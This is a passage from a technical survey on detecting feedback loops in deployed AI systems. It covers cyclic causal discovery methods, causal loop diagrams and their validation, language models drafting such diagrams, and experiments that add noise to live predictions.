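next X = B·(current X) + noise

If disturbances shrink with repeated passes, the values settle at an equilibrium where X = BX + noise holds exactly, and the log records that equilibrium. For a single loop, this happens when the gain is between −1 and 1. In general, every eigenvalue of B must be smaller than 1 in size. (The eigenvalues measure how much repeated multiplication by B stretches or shrinks X.)

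In the search engine, let X be a page's score and Y its clicks, each measured in points from the average:

X = a·Y + noise

Y = b·X + noise

Suppose a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, so the loop gain is 0.2. A page with a score noise of 8 and no click noise starts with a score of 8. That score raises clicks by 3.2, which raises the score to 9.6, and so on until the score settles at 10 and clicks settle at 4.

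The noise has to stay the same while the page settles. If each pass adds new, independent noise, Ni's formula for that case gives a correlation of zero between the score and the clicks in the same row. With fixed noise of equal variance in both variables, the correlation is about 0.75. An analyst who wrongly assumes equilibrium could therefore conclude that the score and the clicks are unrelated even though a loop connects them.

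### Four unknowns and three numbers

Even when the data are equilibria, two variables are not enough to identify a loop from correlations. The model has four unknowns (a, b and the variances of the two noise terms), but the log supplies only three numbers: the variance of the scores, the variance of the clicks and their covariance.

If both noises have a variance of 1, the three numbers in the example are 1.95, 1.81 and 1.41. All four of these systems produce them:

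| Possible world | a | b | Loop gain | Variance of score noise | Variance of click noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing loop | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the score affects clicks | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 1.95 | 0.80 |
| Only clicks affect the score | 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 1.81 |
| Balancing loop | 1.0 | −0.74 | −0.74 | 0.95 | 4.98 |

If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), the variances and the covariance describe the data completely. The analyst then can't determine whether there is a loop, or whether it is reinforcing or balancing, no matter how many pages they add.

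An ordinary regression of clicks on scores estimates the effect at 0.72 instead of the true 0.4 because it assumes that clicks don't affect the score. Ni attributes the error to the loop, which carries noise in the clicks back to the score, so the score is correlated with the noise in the equation for clicks. If an engineer raised a page's score by 10 points and held it there, so that clicks could no longer affect it, clicks would rise by 4 points, not 7.2.

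### What non-Gaussian noise adds

Many disturbances are not Gaussian. For example, a page's traffic may be ordinary on most days and then jump after an earthquake. *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models by Independent Components Analysis* (Lacerda, Spirtes and colleagues, 2012; a conference paper from 2008) extends LiNGAM, a 2006 method for graphs without loops, and shows how to use the shape of the noise to find loops.

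To see how this works, take the world in which only the score affects clicks. If that were the truth, subtracting 0.72 times the score from the clicks would leave pure click noise, which has nothing to do with the score. But if the reinforcing loop is the truth, then

score = 1.25·(score noise) + 0.625·(click noise)

remainder = −0.4·(score noise) + 0.8·(click noise)

The score and the remainder are uncorrelated, since −0.4 × 1.25 and 0.8 × 0.625 cancel, but they are still related because both contain both noises. When an earthquake adds 10 to a page's score noise, its score rises by 12.5 and its remainder falls by 4, so pages with extreme scores tend to have extreme remainders too. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, two mixtures like these can be independent only if both noises are Gaussian. If the noises are not Gaussian, enough data will rule out this world, and the same reasoning rules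 out the other wrong rows of the table.

Independent component analysis (ICA) does this systematically. It searches for combinations of the variables that are independent of each other, and here it finds

X − 0.5Y

Y − 0.4X

These are the two noises, but ICA doesn't reveal which noise belongs to which variable, or on what scale. The natural reading is that X − 0.5Y is the score's noise, which gives a = 0.5. But an analyst can also treat it as the clicks' noise and rearrange it to Y = 2X + (rescaled noise). The other combination then becomes X = 2.5Y + (rescaled noise). So a = 2.5 and b = 2.0 fit the log exactly as well as a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, whatever the distribution of the noise.

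The new pair has a gain of 5, which is 1/0.2. Lacerda and colleagues show that reversing a loop always turns its gain into the reciprocal. A number and its reciprocal have the same sign, so we can still tell from the data whether a single loop is reinforcing or balancing. A graph without loops doesn't have this ambiguity. If a were zero, the first combination would be X alone, which can't be rearranged into an equation for Y.

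*Causal Discovery for Linear Non-Gaussian Models with Disjoint Cycles* (Drton, Garrote-López and colleagues, 2025) proved that, in linear non-Gaussian models whose loops share no variables, two graphs can produce the same data if and only if reversing one or more loops turns one graph into the other. Reversing a loop also moves the arrows that enter it. For example, suppose a page's score and clicks form a loop, and the number of links to the page directly affects only its score. In the reversed version, the links directly affect only its clicks.

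An operator can rule out the reversed version if the code shows that links enter the score and users never see how many links a page has. Ni describes a 2025 method that uses known instruments like this link count. It works even for overlapping loops, but each loop must contain a variable with its own instrument.

### Choosing the stable loop

Lacerda and colleagues choose between the versions by requiring the system to be stable. They would select a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, because a loop with a gain of 0.2 is stable and one with a gain of 5 is not. They prove that if the true system is stable and its loops share no variables, only the true version is stable. When loops overlap, several candidates can be stable. They tested the method on 15,000 simulated rows with five variables, three of them in a loop. The algorithm returned two candidates, one with a gain of 0.6 and the other with its reciprocal,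 and the stable one was correct.

The requirement excludes runaway growth by assumption. Operators most want to catch reinforcing loops with a gain above 1, but such a loop doesn't settle until it reaches some limit. Rows collected while it grows are not equilibria, and the system is no longer linear once it has settled. For a single loop, the method selects a gain between −1 and 1 regardless of what happened earlier.

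Stability also depends on whether a variable affects its own next value, which equilibrium data cannot show. Lacerda and colleagues say so, and for this step they assume that no variable does. Suppose instead that a page's score grows by 10 per cent on each pass, while a rule against overexposure subtracts a quarter of a point for every point of clicks:

next X = 1.1·X − 0.25·Y + noise

next Y = 0.5·Y + X + noise

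This system settles to an equilibrium, where collecting the terms gives X = 2.5Y and Y = 2X, plus rescaled noise, so the pair that the method rejects is now the correct one. The method would predict that holding a page's score 10 points higher adds 4 points of clicks, but it would eventually add 20.

Ni gives a different stability condition for systems that adjust continuously instead of in separate passes. A balancing loop between two variables satisfies this condition at any strength. Gains of −0.25 and −4 are then both stable, so requiring stability doesn't rule out either one.

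### Testing for independence

An older approach, which works even with Gaussian noise, looks for conditional independence, where two variables are unrelated among cases that share the same values of certain others. *A Discovery Algorithm for Directed Cyclic Graphs* (Richardson 2013, originally a 1996 conference paper) describes the Cyclic Causal Discovery (CCD) algorithm, which can sometimes find a loop this way.

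Richardson's main example has four variables. In terms of the search engine, links to a page affect its score, public holidays affect its clicks, and the score and clicks affect each other:

links → score ⇄ clicks ← holidays

Links and holidays are unrelated, both overall and among pages with the same score and the same clicks. The second result is unusual, since fixing a common effect normally makes its causes related. Here they stay unrelated because fixing X and Y also fixes X − aY and Y − bX. Of the two causes, only links affect the first quantity and only holidays affect the second.

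Only two graphs fit the full pattern of independences in this example, and both contain the loop. In the other graph, links affect clicks and holidays affect the score. Independence tests can therefore reveal a loop when there are two suitable outside causes, even though the covariance of score and clicks alone could not.

CCD assumes that the log contains every common cause and that no independence arises because effects happen to cancel. It outputs features that all the remaining graphs share, such as "X affects Y", but doesn't estimate how strong the effects are. Lacerda and colleagues point out that the set of remaining graphs can be large, and that some of the graphs may not fit the covariances.

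CCD also relies on a rule called d-separation, which says which independences follow from a graph. The rule is valid for linear loops, but it can fail for non-linear ones. Suppose two outside factors, A and B, control how strongly clicks and scores affect each other, and both lie between −1 and 1:

X = A·Y + noise

Y = B·X + noise

d-separation wrongly implies that A and B are independent among pages with the same X and Y. Ni explains that the probability formula for a system with a loop contains an extra factor, which for two variables is |1 − gain|. In the linear example, this factor is the constant 0.8, so it doesn't affect which variables are dependent. Here it is |1 − A·B|, which can't be written as a function of A times a function of B. This makes A and B dependent among those pages, so CCD could draw the wrong conclusion.

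A rule called sigma-separation avoids this mistake by taking strongly connected components into account. A strongly connected component is a maximal set of variables that can all reach one another along the arrows, such as the score and the clicks. Fixing a variable in the middle of a chain blocks the influence passing through it under d-separation, but under sigma-separation it does so only if the variable has an arrow on that chain leading out of its component. Fixing the score therefore doesn't block the path from links through the score to clicks.

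In *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles*, Mooij and Claassen (2020) used this rule to examine Fast Causal Inference (FCI), a standard algorithm for graphs with hidden common causes but no loops. Earlier tests had found, surprisingly, that FCI was about as accurate on data from systems with loops. Mooij and Claassen proved that its output is still correct for such systems if every subset of the equations has a unique solution and the independences in the data match sigma-separation. They also assume that the way cases enter the data does not bias it, which would probably not hold for a lender whose log contains only approved applicants.

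FCI can handle hundreds or even thousands of variables if the graph is sparse, but in this general setting it can't confirm a loop. Every graph with loops has a loop-free counterpart with exactly the same independences, so independence tests can't tell the two apart. For a loop between score and clicks, the counterpart has a one-way arrow from score to clicks, and each outside cause of either variable affects both. Richardson's example is an exception only because it uses d-separation, which requires linear relations or another special case, such as discrete variables.

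FCI can rule out particular loops. Suppose links affect the score, and among pages with the same score the number of links is unrelated to clicks. If clicks also raised the score, pages that reached the same score with fewer links would tend to have more clicks. Since they don't, clicks do not affect the score, and there is no loop between the two.

### Which variables share a loop

An operator who only wants to know whether two variables are in a loop doesn't need the loop's direction or strength. *Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles* (Madaleno, Pereira and Markham, 2026) addresses this simpler problem by recovering the strongly connected components and the arrows between them.

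In the five-variable test of Lacerda and colleagues, the simplified graph is

x1 → {x2, x3, x4} → x5

Reversing the loop changes the arrows inside the braces, and the arrow from x1 now points to x4 instead of x2. The graph between the groups stays the same. Madaleno and colleagues prove that any two linear non-Gaussian models that fit the same data have the same graph between groups, provided there are no hidden common causes and at most one noise term is Gaussian. The proof doesn't require the system to be stable or its loops to be separate.

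Their algorithm runs ICA, accepts any valid matching of noises to variables, deletes effects below a threshold and groups the variables that can reach each other. If the threshold is too low, a false effect can join two groups and create a loop that isn't there. If it is too high, the algorithm can delete a weak but real effect and break a true loop.

In simulations with 10 variables, some systems were unstable, with a largest eigenvalue of 1.5. The algorithm's graph between components became almost perfect as the sample grew, but the detailed arrows did not. This confirms the theorem, but it doesn't show that the method would detect runaway growth in practice, because the simulation solved the equations directly. A system with those effects that updates in passes would never reach the solution.

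Drton and colleagues recover more detail under stricter assumptions. Their method requires that loops share no variables and that the noise is skewed, with a longer tail on one side. The algorithm uses variances, covariances and third moments (averages of products of three values) to find loops that no outside variable affects. It calculates the strengths of the effects within those loops, removes the loops' influence from the other variables by regression, and repeats. In a loop of two variables, the strength of an effect is one of two solutions to a quadratic equation. One solution corresponds to the loop and the other to its reversal, like the 0.4 and 2.0 in the search example.

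In their largest simulation, with 60 variables and 100,000 rows, the algorithm got nearly 80 per cent of the arrows right for the more favourable type of noise. With only 24 variables, the method of Lacerda and colleagues failed to finish within 24 hours in any of 25 runs, because it had to search through too many ways of matching noise terms to variables.

### How much data a loop needs

Oh, Han and Park (2026), in *The Statistical Cost of Causal Discovery with Feedback*, derived the first lower bound on the number of rows needed to recover components and the arrows between them:

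rows needed ≥ constant × [s·log(e·p/s) + d·log(e·p/d)]

Here p is the number of variables, s is the size of the largest component, d is the largest number of outside variables that directly affect one component, and e is about 2.718. The s term reflects the data needed to work out which variables belong to each component, and the d term reflects the data needed to find which outside variables directly affect it. With fewer rows, every method has a substantial chance of error on at least some systems.

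For 50 variables, a largest component of 3 and 2 outside causes, the bracket comes to about 20. Increasing the number of variables to 500 raises it only to 31, but increasing the largest component to 10 among the original 50 raises it to 35. Adding variables to a large loop therefore increases the number of rows needed much more than adding the same number outside it. The formula doesn't give an actual number of rows, because that also depends on the constant.

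The same paper introduces an algorithm, BlockExo, whose data requirements grow with s, d and p in the same way. It looks for the smallest group of variables that nothing else affects:

1. Take a candidate group and use regression to remove its influence from the remaining variables.
2. Test whether what is left of those variables is independent of the group. If it is, none of them affects the group.
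3. Keep the smallest group that passes. The score alone would fail because clicks affect it, but the score and clicks together can pass.
4. Set the group aside, find the next one after adjusting for earlier variables, and record which of those it needed. These are the group's outside causes.

In simulations with 50 variables and at most one outside cause per component, BlockExo recovered the whole graph between components in all 20 runs, using 384 rows when the loops were separate pairs and 512 when they overlapped. With up to two outside causes, it needed 512 rows for separate pairs and 768 for overlapping loops. With at most one outside cause and the same sample sizes as BlockExo, the method of Madaleno and colleagues succeeded in 12 of the 20 runs for separate pairs and 13 for overlapping loops. The algorithm of Drton and colleagues never recovered the whole graph, though its own tests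 had used at least 10,000 rows.

Weak loops need much more data than these figures suggest. BlockExo's guarantee depends on how clearly the tests separate a correct group from an incorrect one, and halving that separation can quadruple the rows required. As the two effects in a loop approach zero, the data become almost the same as data from a system with no loop. All the simulated data followed the linear model that BlockExo assumes, so the results can't show how well it works on other kinds of data.

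### Hidden causes

Apart from FCI, the methods so far assume that the log contains every common cause. When it doesn't, hidden causes can imitate a loop. At equilibrium, the search example gives

score = 1.25·(score noise) + 0.625·(click noise)

clicks = 0.5·(score noise) + 1.25·(click noise)

Now suppose there is no loop, but two unrecorded influences affect both variables. A unit of breaking news adds 1.25 points to a page's score and 0.5 to its clicks, and a unit of seasonal interest adds 0.625 to the score and 1.25 to the clicks. If the score and clicks have hardly any noise of their own, the log looks almost the same as before. ICA would report a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that there is a loop with a gain of 0.2.

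Jin, Lang and colleagues (2025) use the shape of the noise to distinguish loops from hidden causes in *Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders*. Their method, BayCausal, assumes that the hidden causes are Gaussian and that each recorded variable's own noise is not. A version of ICA that tolerates Gaussian noise then identifies the effects among the recorded variables. If the loops are stable and share no variables, this gives a single graph with the direction and strength of each effect. The analyst can then subtract those effects and, under further conditions, estimate how the hidden causes affect the recorded variables.

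Jin and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption by saying that a hidden cause usually combines many small influences, whose total is close to Gaussian. That is reasonable for something like the general state of the economy, but it poorly describes an earthquake or a server failure, which are large and rare.

Dai, Albrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Equivalence in Linear Non-Gaussian Latent-Variable Cyclic Causal Models*, place no restrictions on how hidden variables connect to the others or on how loops overlap. They work out exactly which graphs can't be distinguished with any amount of data, and there are often many. With five variables, two of them hidden, they counted 480,640 graphs without redundant hidden variables. These fall into only 783 groups of indistinguishable graphs, an average of more than 600 per group.

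Dai and colleagues' algorithm recovers the right group if the analyst can estimate the mixture of noises perfectly. That requires overcomplete ICA, which estimates more independent sources than there are recorded variables and is known to perform poorly in practice. They describe it as more of a proof of concept.

Non-linear loops are even harder to find. Ni reports an identification result for two variables with Gaussian noise, but it doesn't extend to larger systems. *Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders* (Sethuraman and Fekri, 2025) handles many variables, non-linear effects and hidden causes together, but it uses data from interventions.

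The methods for purely observational data differ both in what they assume and in what they recover:

| Method | Main assumptions | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| CCD (Richardson) | d-separation holds, no hidden causes | Some effects between variables, including loops, without strengths |
| FCI (Mooij and Claassen) | Sigma-separation holds, hidden causes allowed | Some effects and their absence; it can rule out a loop but not confirm one |
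| Lacerda and colleagues | Linear, non-Gaussian, no hidden causes | Arrows and strengths, up to loop reversal |
| Drton and colleagues | As above, with skewed noise and separate loops | Arrows and strengths, up to loop reversal |
| Madaleno and colleagues; BlockExo (Oh and colleagues) | Linear, non-Gaussian, no hidden causes | Which variables share a loop, and the arrows between components |
| BayCausal (Jin and colleagues) | Linear, Gaussian hidden causes, non-Gaussian noise, separate stable loops | A single graph with arrows and strengths |
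| Dai and colleagues | Linear, non-Gaussian, any hidden causes | A group of indistinguishable graphs |

### Would the assumptions hold in a deployed AI system?

The best candidate for cyclic causal discovery is a system with many separate cases, each with its own fast loop. A search engine has thousands of pages, and if it rescores them every few minutes, each page's loop may well settle within a day. Daily averages in the log then approximately fit the equilibrium model, provided the disturbances also last all day. If the disturbances change from minute to minute, each daily average combines hundreds of small shocks and is close to Gaussian, so it loses the non-Gaussianity that ICA relies on.

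Lacerda and colleagues also require every variable to have some noise of its own, but a model's score is often an exact function of recorded features. If the score is always half the clicks, all the pages lie on one straight line and ICA has no second source of variation to separate from the first. This is the same lack of overlap as before, and avoiding it requires the score to vary for some other reason, such as the text of the page.

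Cyclic causal discovery is much less suited to loops that run through retraining. If a hospital retrains its risk model once a year, this year's deaths change next year's model but not this year's scores, so within one year's records the effect can run only from scores to deaths. To find the effect of deaths on later scores, the analyst would need a table with one row per version of the model. That table would be very short, and its rows would not be independent, because each version depends on the one before. Some systems also never settle, like the hospital whose readmission rate kept alternating.

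A log that covers several versions of a system can also mislead. Suppose that in spring a search engine features high-scoring pages but its classifier does not use clicks, and that in summer the classifier uses clicks but the engine no longer features pages. The combined log contains the effect of scores on clicks and the effect of clicks on scores, although neither version had a loop. No single matrix B is correct for all the rows. The analyst can study each version separately, with smaller samples, or compare the versions and treat the update as a natural experiment.

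Many logs also record categories, such as click or no click and high or low risk, while the linear methods are meant for continuous variables. Independence tests can handle categories, but deployed systems often combine discrete data with feedback and hidden confounding, and Ni lists that combination as a subject for future research.

The real data in these studies come from fields other than AI. Dai and colleagues analysed the daily returns of 14 Hong Kong companies and found that major banks were central causes. Jin and colleagues used a study of women with HIV, and Sethuraman and Fekri used experiments on genes. Oh and colleagues relied on synthetic data, as did Madaleno and colleagues, who knew of no public dataset that had both loops and a true graph researchers agree on.

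An AI operator might be able to supply a test case with a known loop. The code shows how recorded clicks enter a score, and the operator can add noise to published scores, as Wager and colleagues did, to measure how much of each change feeds back into later scores. An analyst could then run cyclic causal discovery algorithms on the ordinary log from the same system and check whether they find the known loop.

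## What do causal loop diagrams contribute?

Cyclic causal discovery can find loops only among the variables in a log. A causal loop diagram, which is a drawing of variables and signed causal links, can also include variables nobody has recorded. People use it to set out the loops they suspect. The method comes from system dynamics, a field founded by the engineer Jay Forrester that uses diagrams and simulations to study feedback in complex systems such as companies and cities.

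### Signs and delays

An arrow marked "+" means that, other things being equal, the effect moves in the same direction as the cause, and one marked "−" means that it moves in the opposite direction. Two short bars across an arrow indicate a delay.

A loop with an even number of negative arrows, including zero, is reinforcing, and a loop with an odd number is balancing. This is because the loop gain is the product of the effects along the loop, and a product is negative only if an odd number of its factors are negative.

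*Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams*, an article in The Systems Thinker by the MIT management professor John Sterman, describes counting negative links as the fast way to tell whether a loop is reinforcing or balancing. It recommends a slower method, which is to imagine a small rise in one variable, follow its effects around the loop, and see whether they push the variable further up or back down. It is easy to mislabel or miscount an arrow, and a single wrong sign makes a reinforcing loop look like a balancing one.

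*Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) includes a diagram of lending based on credit scores. Payments raise a group's average credit score and defaults lower it. A higher score brings the group more loans, and so more borrowers. If more borrowers mean both more payments and more defaults, there is a reinforcing loop through payments and a balancing loop through defaults.

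### A video recommender

Suppose a video site predicts how interested a user is in cooking and uses the prediction to decide how many cooking videos to show:

predicted interest →(+) exposure →(+) watching →(+) training data →(+) predicted interest

This loop has no negative arrows, so it is reinforcing. It closes even if the user's tastes stay the same because, as Pagan and colleagues point out, the time people spend watching something depends on what the system recommended.

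But a user who sees too many cooking videos may get bored and skip them. It would be wrong to deal with this by marking the arrow from exposure to watching "+ or −". Sterman advises that an ambiguous sign usually means there are two causal paths, and that the diagram should show both. Here the other path is

exposure →(+) boredom →(−) watching

The loop that passes through boredom has one negative arrow, so it is balancing.

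The drawing doesn't show which loop is stronger. To find out what would happen, a modeller has to assume some numbers, for example:

boredom (share of videos skipped) = b × videos shown

videos watched = videos shown × (1 − boredom)

videos shown next week = videos shown + 0.5 × videos watched

Under the last rule, each video watched stays in the training data and raises predicted interest enough to add half a video to the weekly feed. The table starts with 20 cooking videos a week and compares weak boredom (b = 0.01) with strong boredom (b = 0.03).

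| Week | Weak boredom: shown | Weak boredom: watched | Strong boredom: shown | Strong boredom: watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 16.0 | 20 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 28 | 20.2 | 24 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 38 | 23.6 | 27 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 50 | 25.0 | 30 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 62 | 23.5 | 31 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 74 | 19.2 | 32 | 1.0 |

Both simulations have the same diagram, with the same signs. With weak boredom, watching rises for three weeks before it falls, while with strong boredom it falls from the start. An analyst with only the first three weeks of the weak-boredom log would see steady growth and might not suspect a balancing loop.

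The simulation also shows a gap in the diagram. The site keeps showing more cooking videos even as the user watches fewer, because the rules give skips no effect on what it shows. The modeller can ask the site's engineers whether a skip lowers predicted interest, and add an arrow if it does.

### Which loop dominates?

Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein (2019), in *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter*, introduced a way to measure how much each loop contributes at every step of a simulation. Their method, Loops that Matter, has three stages:

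1. For each arrow, calculate how much the effect would have changed if only that cause had changed. Divide the size of this by the size of the actual change, and give the result the sign of the arrow. This is the link score.
2. Multiply the link scores around each loop to get its loop score.
3. Divide each loop score by the total size of all the loop scores. A loop is dominant if its share is at least half.

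Arrows that add to or drain an accumulating quantity, such as the training data, have a slightly different formula for the first stage.

Take the first week with weak boredom. The number of videos shown rises from 20 to 28, boredom rises from 20 to 28 per cent, and the number watched rises by 4.16. The extra exposure alone would have raised watching from 16 to 28 × 0.80 = 22.4, an increase of 6.4. The extra boredom alone would have lowered it to 20 × 0.72 = 14.4, a fall of 1.6. The link scores are therefore

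exposure → watching: 6.4/4.16 = 1.54

boredom → watching: −1.6/4.16 = −0.38

Every other arrow scores 1 because its effect has only one cause, so the two loops have these same scores. The reinforcing loop's share is 1.54/(1.54 + 0.38), or 80 per cent. Over the next four weeks it falls to 72, 62, 50 and 38 per cent, so the boredom loop becomes dominant around week 4. When boredom is strong, the reinforcing loop starts at 40 per cent and never dominates.

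Schoenberg and colleagues tested the method on models that other researchers had already analysed. In one, a product spreads by word of mouth from a single person through a market of a million. The reinforcing loop dominated until about year 9.6, when adoption was fastest, and then the balancing loop took over because fewer potential customers remained. This matched the standard explanation of the model.

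The method can compare loops, but its scores don't measure gain. A loop on its own always scores 1, whether its gain is 0.1 or 1.1, so an operator can't tell from the score whether a disturbance will grow. All the scores are also zero when nothing is changing, so they would give no information about the lender whose default rate had settled at 40 per cent.

It is also poorly suited to systems driven mainly by outside events, such as a recommender during a big marketing campaign. Schoenberg and colleagues recommend an older method called Loop Impact for these systems. *The Concept of Average Loop Impact as a System-Wide Measure* (2020) explains that Loop Impact measures a loop's effect on each accumulating quantity separately and doesn't give a single figure for a loop that contains several such quantities.

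Both methods analyse a simulation, not the deployed system. If the modeller assumes weak boredom but real users have strong boredom, Loops that Matter will identify the wrong loop as dominant for the first few weeks.

### Building a diagram

Modellers get their variables and arrows from interviews, documents and group sessions. In the British study *How can health be further integrated in urban development policymaking*, a researcher picked out explicit and implied causal statements from a summary of interviews. Colleagues helped combine them into one diagram, and the team checked its structure against quotations from the interviews.

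Group discussion can change the arrows in a causal loop diagram. In *Exploring and Mapping Expert Views on the Mechanisms Contributing to Patients' Demand*, a study of unnecessary medical care, experts sometimes first linked a factor directly to patients' demand, then described a more detailed path later in the session. The researchers prioritized the detailed version because it contained more information. In the recommender, someone might begin with "more exposure means more watching" and only later mention boredom.

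Martin and colleagues want the people an AI system affects to take part in these sessions and learn to use the method themselves. *Enhancing AI-Based Clinical Interventions through Community-Based System Dynamics* describes training of this kind in medicine, where workshops taught 25 clinicians to draw causal loop diagrams with the aim of making AI in healthcare fairer and more effective.

Participants can contribute to a causal loop diagram without understanding the whole system. In *Refining the causal loop diagram*, Crielaard, Uleman and colleagues (2022) ask experts only about the parts they know, store the answers in the diagram, and use a computer to calculate what happens when all the parts interact. For example, an engineer could supply the retraining schedule, and a user researcher could estimate how quickly people get bored.

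### What a diagram adds to the logs

A diagram can show that an important variable is missing from the data. Martin and colleagues discuss an American healthcare algorithm that used patients' past spending to estimate how much care they needed. Black patients spent less because they had poorer access to care, so the algorithm tended to underestimate their needs, which made them less likely to get extra help. If going without that help also kept their later spending low, the algorithm's next estimates would be too low as well.

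The variable that explains this possible loop, access to care, is missing from a table of spending and risk scores. Martin and colleagues think the designers would probably have avoided the mistake if African American patients had helped define the problem. They did not test this, and the patients would also have needed to know that the algorithm used spending to measure need.

Some loops pass through other organisations, so no single company's log contains all their steps. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of a company that uses a language model to write articles, which the model's developer later scrapes to train a new version. The developer may not know which articles came from its own model, and the company may not know that the developer collected them. On the video site, there could be a similar loop through the people who make the videos:

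exposure →(+) creators' income →(+) new cooking videos →(+) exposure

Creators may need months to respond, and marking this delay on the diagram helps an analyst decide how long a record to collect. Delays also help the analyst decide how often to measure, because lag-based methods can miss a loop if the log's time intervals are longer than the loop's steps.

Diagrams can also supply assumptions that other methods need. For example, a diagram can specify which variable in a loop an outside cause directly affects, and cyclic causal discovery can use this to rule out the reversed version of the loop. People who aren't sure where to start can use the five types of loop in Pagan and colleagues' classification as a checklist.

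### Wrong and missing arrows

An arrow in a causal loop diagram is a hypothesis. *Long drives and red tape*, a study of veterans' access to healthcare, says that its arrows show what the participants believe about cause and effect and do not imply a formal causal inference. Sterman warns against drawing an arrow just because two variables are correlated. Ice cream sales and murders, for example, are correlated because hot weather raises both.

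Some researchers include a link only if several people mention it. *Farming system dynamics and sustainability pathways in three districts of Jimma zone*, a study in Ethiopia, kept a link only if at least three participants had reported it and it had come up in at least two separate interviews or group discussions. This removes isolated misunderstandings, but it can't correct a mistaken belief that many participants share. It could also exclude real links in an AI system, where perhaps only one engineer knows that the training program discards skipped videos.

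Researchers often validate a causal loop diagram by asking more experts to review it. In *Advancing the application of systems thinking in health*, a study of newborn deaths in Uganda, nine specialists judged whether each variable and relationship existed, whether the arrows pointed the right way and whether any important causes were missing. Such a review can find omissions, but the reviewers may share the assumptions of the group that built the diagram.

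Turning a diagram into a simulation does not make it more accurate. Goodarzi and Canbaz (2025), in *Modeling Bias Evolution in Fashion Recommender Systems*, drew a loop in which biased recommendations lead to biased interactions, which then bias later recommendations. They built a simulation from a more detailed version and concluded that biases from data and design choices matter more than users' biases, and that current methods of reducing bias help to some extent. But they had not yet calibrated the model with real click records, and they call it conceptual. They also treated users' biases as constants. And they assumed that any attempt to reduce bias improves the recommendations overall, so the simulation can't provide independent evidence that these methods work.

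To find out whether an arrow is real, an operator needs data about that effect. The Zillow updates, for example, provided a test of the arrow from estimates to asking prices. A missing arrow is also a testable claim. In the recommender diagram, predicted interest affects watching only through exposure. If a fault kept the feed unchanged for a week while the predictions changed, watching should not respond to the new predictions. If it did, the diagram would be missing a path, such as a notification that also uses the predictions.

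### Diagrams drawn by language models

Language models can now turn a written description into a causal loop diagram. *From text to map* (Hosseinichimeh, Majumdar and colleagues) tested an early program, the System Dynamics Bot, on 20 published diagrams with their accompanying texts, and on written answers from 30 people that three modellers had turned into diagrams. The program found about 60 per cent of the links between variables. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Causal Loop Diagram Generation* (Liu, 2025) found that, with carefully designed prompts, language models could match the quality of experts' diagrams for simple structures.

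*How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven AI models on texts about nonsense words, so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge. A typical sentence had the form "the more X there are, the fewer Y there are". The models took 24 of these tests and 18 tests of whether they followed instructions, such as to include at least eight feedback loops.

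GPT-4.5 did best, scoring 92.9 per cent overall and 100 per cent on the nonsense texts, where the average was about 53 per cent. GPT-4o found every link but failed 14 of the 24 tests, each time because it marked a positive link as negative when the text said that less of one thing meant less of another. One such error in the recommender's main loop would make the loop appear to be balancing. On the instruction tests, even the best models tended to include too few loops.

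A larger benchmark a year later had 53 tests, and a model passed a test only if its variables, arrows and signs all matched the correct answer. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) reports that cloud models scored 75 to 89 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, passing 47 tests. The best model run locally, a compressed version of Kimi K2.5, scored 77 per cent.

Some of the weaknesses were in skills that matter for finding loops. No model passed more than two of the three tests of harder causal reasoning, such as distinguishing a direct effect from one caused by feedback. When the instructions limited the diagram's size, cloud models added extra links in 33 per cent of cases and local models in 49 per cent. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

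A perfect score on these tests would only mean that a model had accurately converted the text into a diagram. The text in the nonsense tests is true by definition, but a company's account of its own recommender may be wrong or leave out boredom.

*The Agentic Leash* (2026) applies the technique to a suspected AI feedback loop. From a paragraph about how online misinformation affects AI hallucinations, Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted a fuzzy cognitive map, a similar kind of diagram with a weight on each arrow. A person's map of the same paragraph had only five arrows and four variables, all of which were also in the model's map, including hallucinations, misinformation and malicious actors. When the researchers ran the person's map as a simulation, it settled into alternating between two states. The source article never mentions this cycle, though its causal claims imply it. The simulation used no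 measurements of misinformation or hallucinations, so it can't show whether the cycle really happens.

Language models can also review diagrams that people have drawn. *Evaluation and Review of Causal Loop Diagrams using Large Language Models* proposes this as a cheap preliminary check on a diagram's causal structure and coverage, since expert reviews are expensive and often miss some stakeholders' views. A model might well suggest boredom to the video site's team, because people have written a lot about it, but it is less likely to identify an undocumented rule in the site's training program.

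## How do randomised experiments detect feedback?

An operator can test an arrow in a causal loop diagram by randomly varying its cause, so that no confounder can explain the result. These experiments differ mainly in how far they depart from the model's real predictions, and therefore in how much harm they can do.

### Adding noise to live predictions

Wager and colleagues define feedback by comparison with a model that publishes nothing, so the obvious experiment is to switch the model off for some cases. But predictive models are often so deeply built into other software that nobody knows what that software should do without a prediction. Engineers could instead switch off one suspected feedback route, such as the box of featured results. That would detect only feedback through that route, and engineers can't list every route in advance in a large system where many classifiers feed into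 each other.

Wager and colleagues therefore leave the model running and add a little random noise to what it publishes. They assume that feedback adds an amount f to tomorrow's prediction, which depends only on the prediction published today. In the simplest case, f is the loop gain β times that prediction. Regressing tomorrow's predictions on today's noise gives an estimate of it:

estimated β = covariance of tomorrow's prediction and today's noise / variance of the noise

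Suppose an engineer adds 0.1 to the scores of half the pages, chosen at random, and subtracts 0.1 from the rest. If the next day's scores average 1.52 for the first half and 1.48 for the second, a gap of 0.2 in the published scores has produced a gap of 0.04, so β is 0.04/0.2 = 0.2.

The precision of the estimate depends on how large the noise is compared with the ordinary variation in scores:

standard error = natural spread / (spread of the noise × √number of cases)

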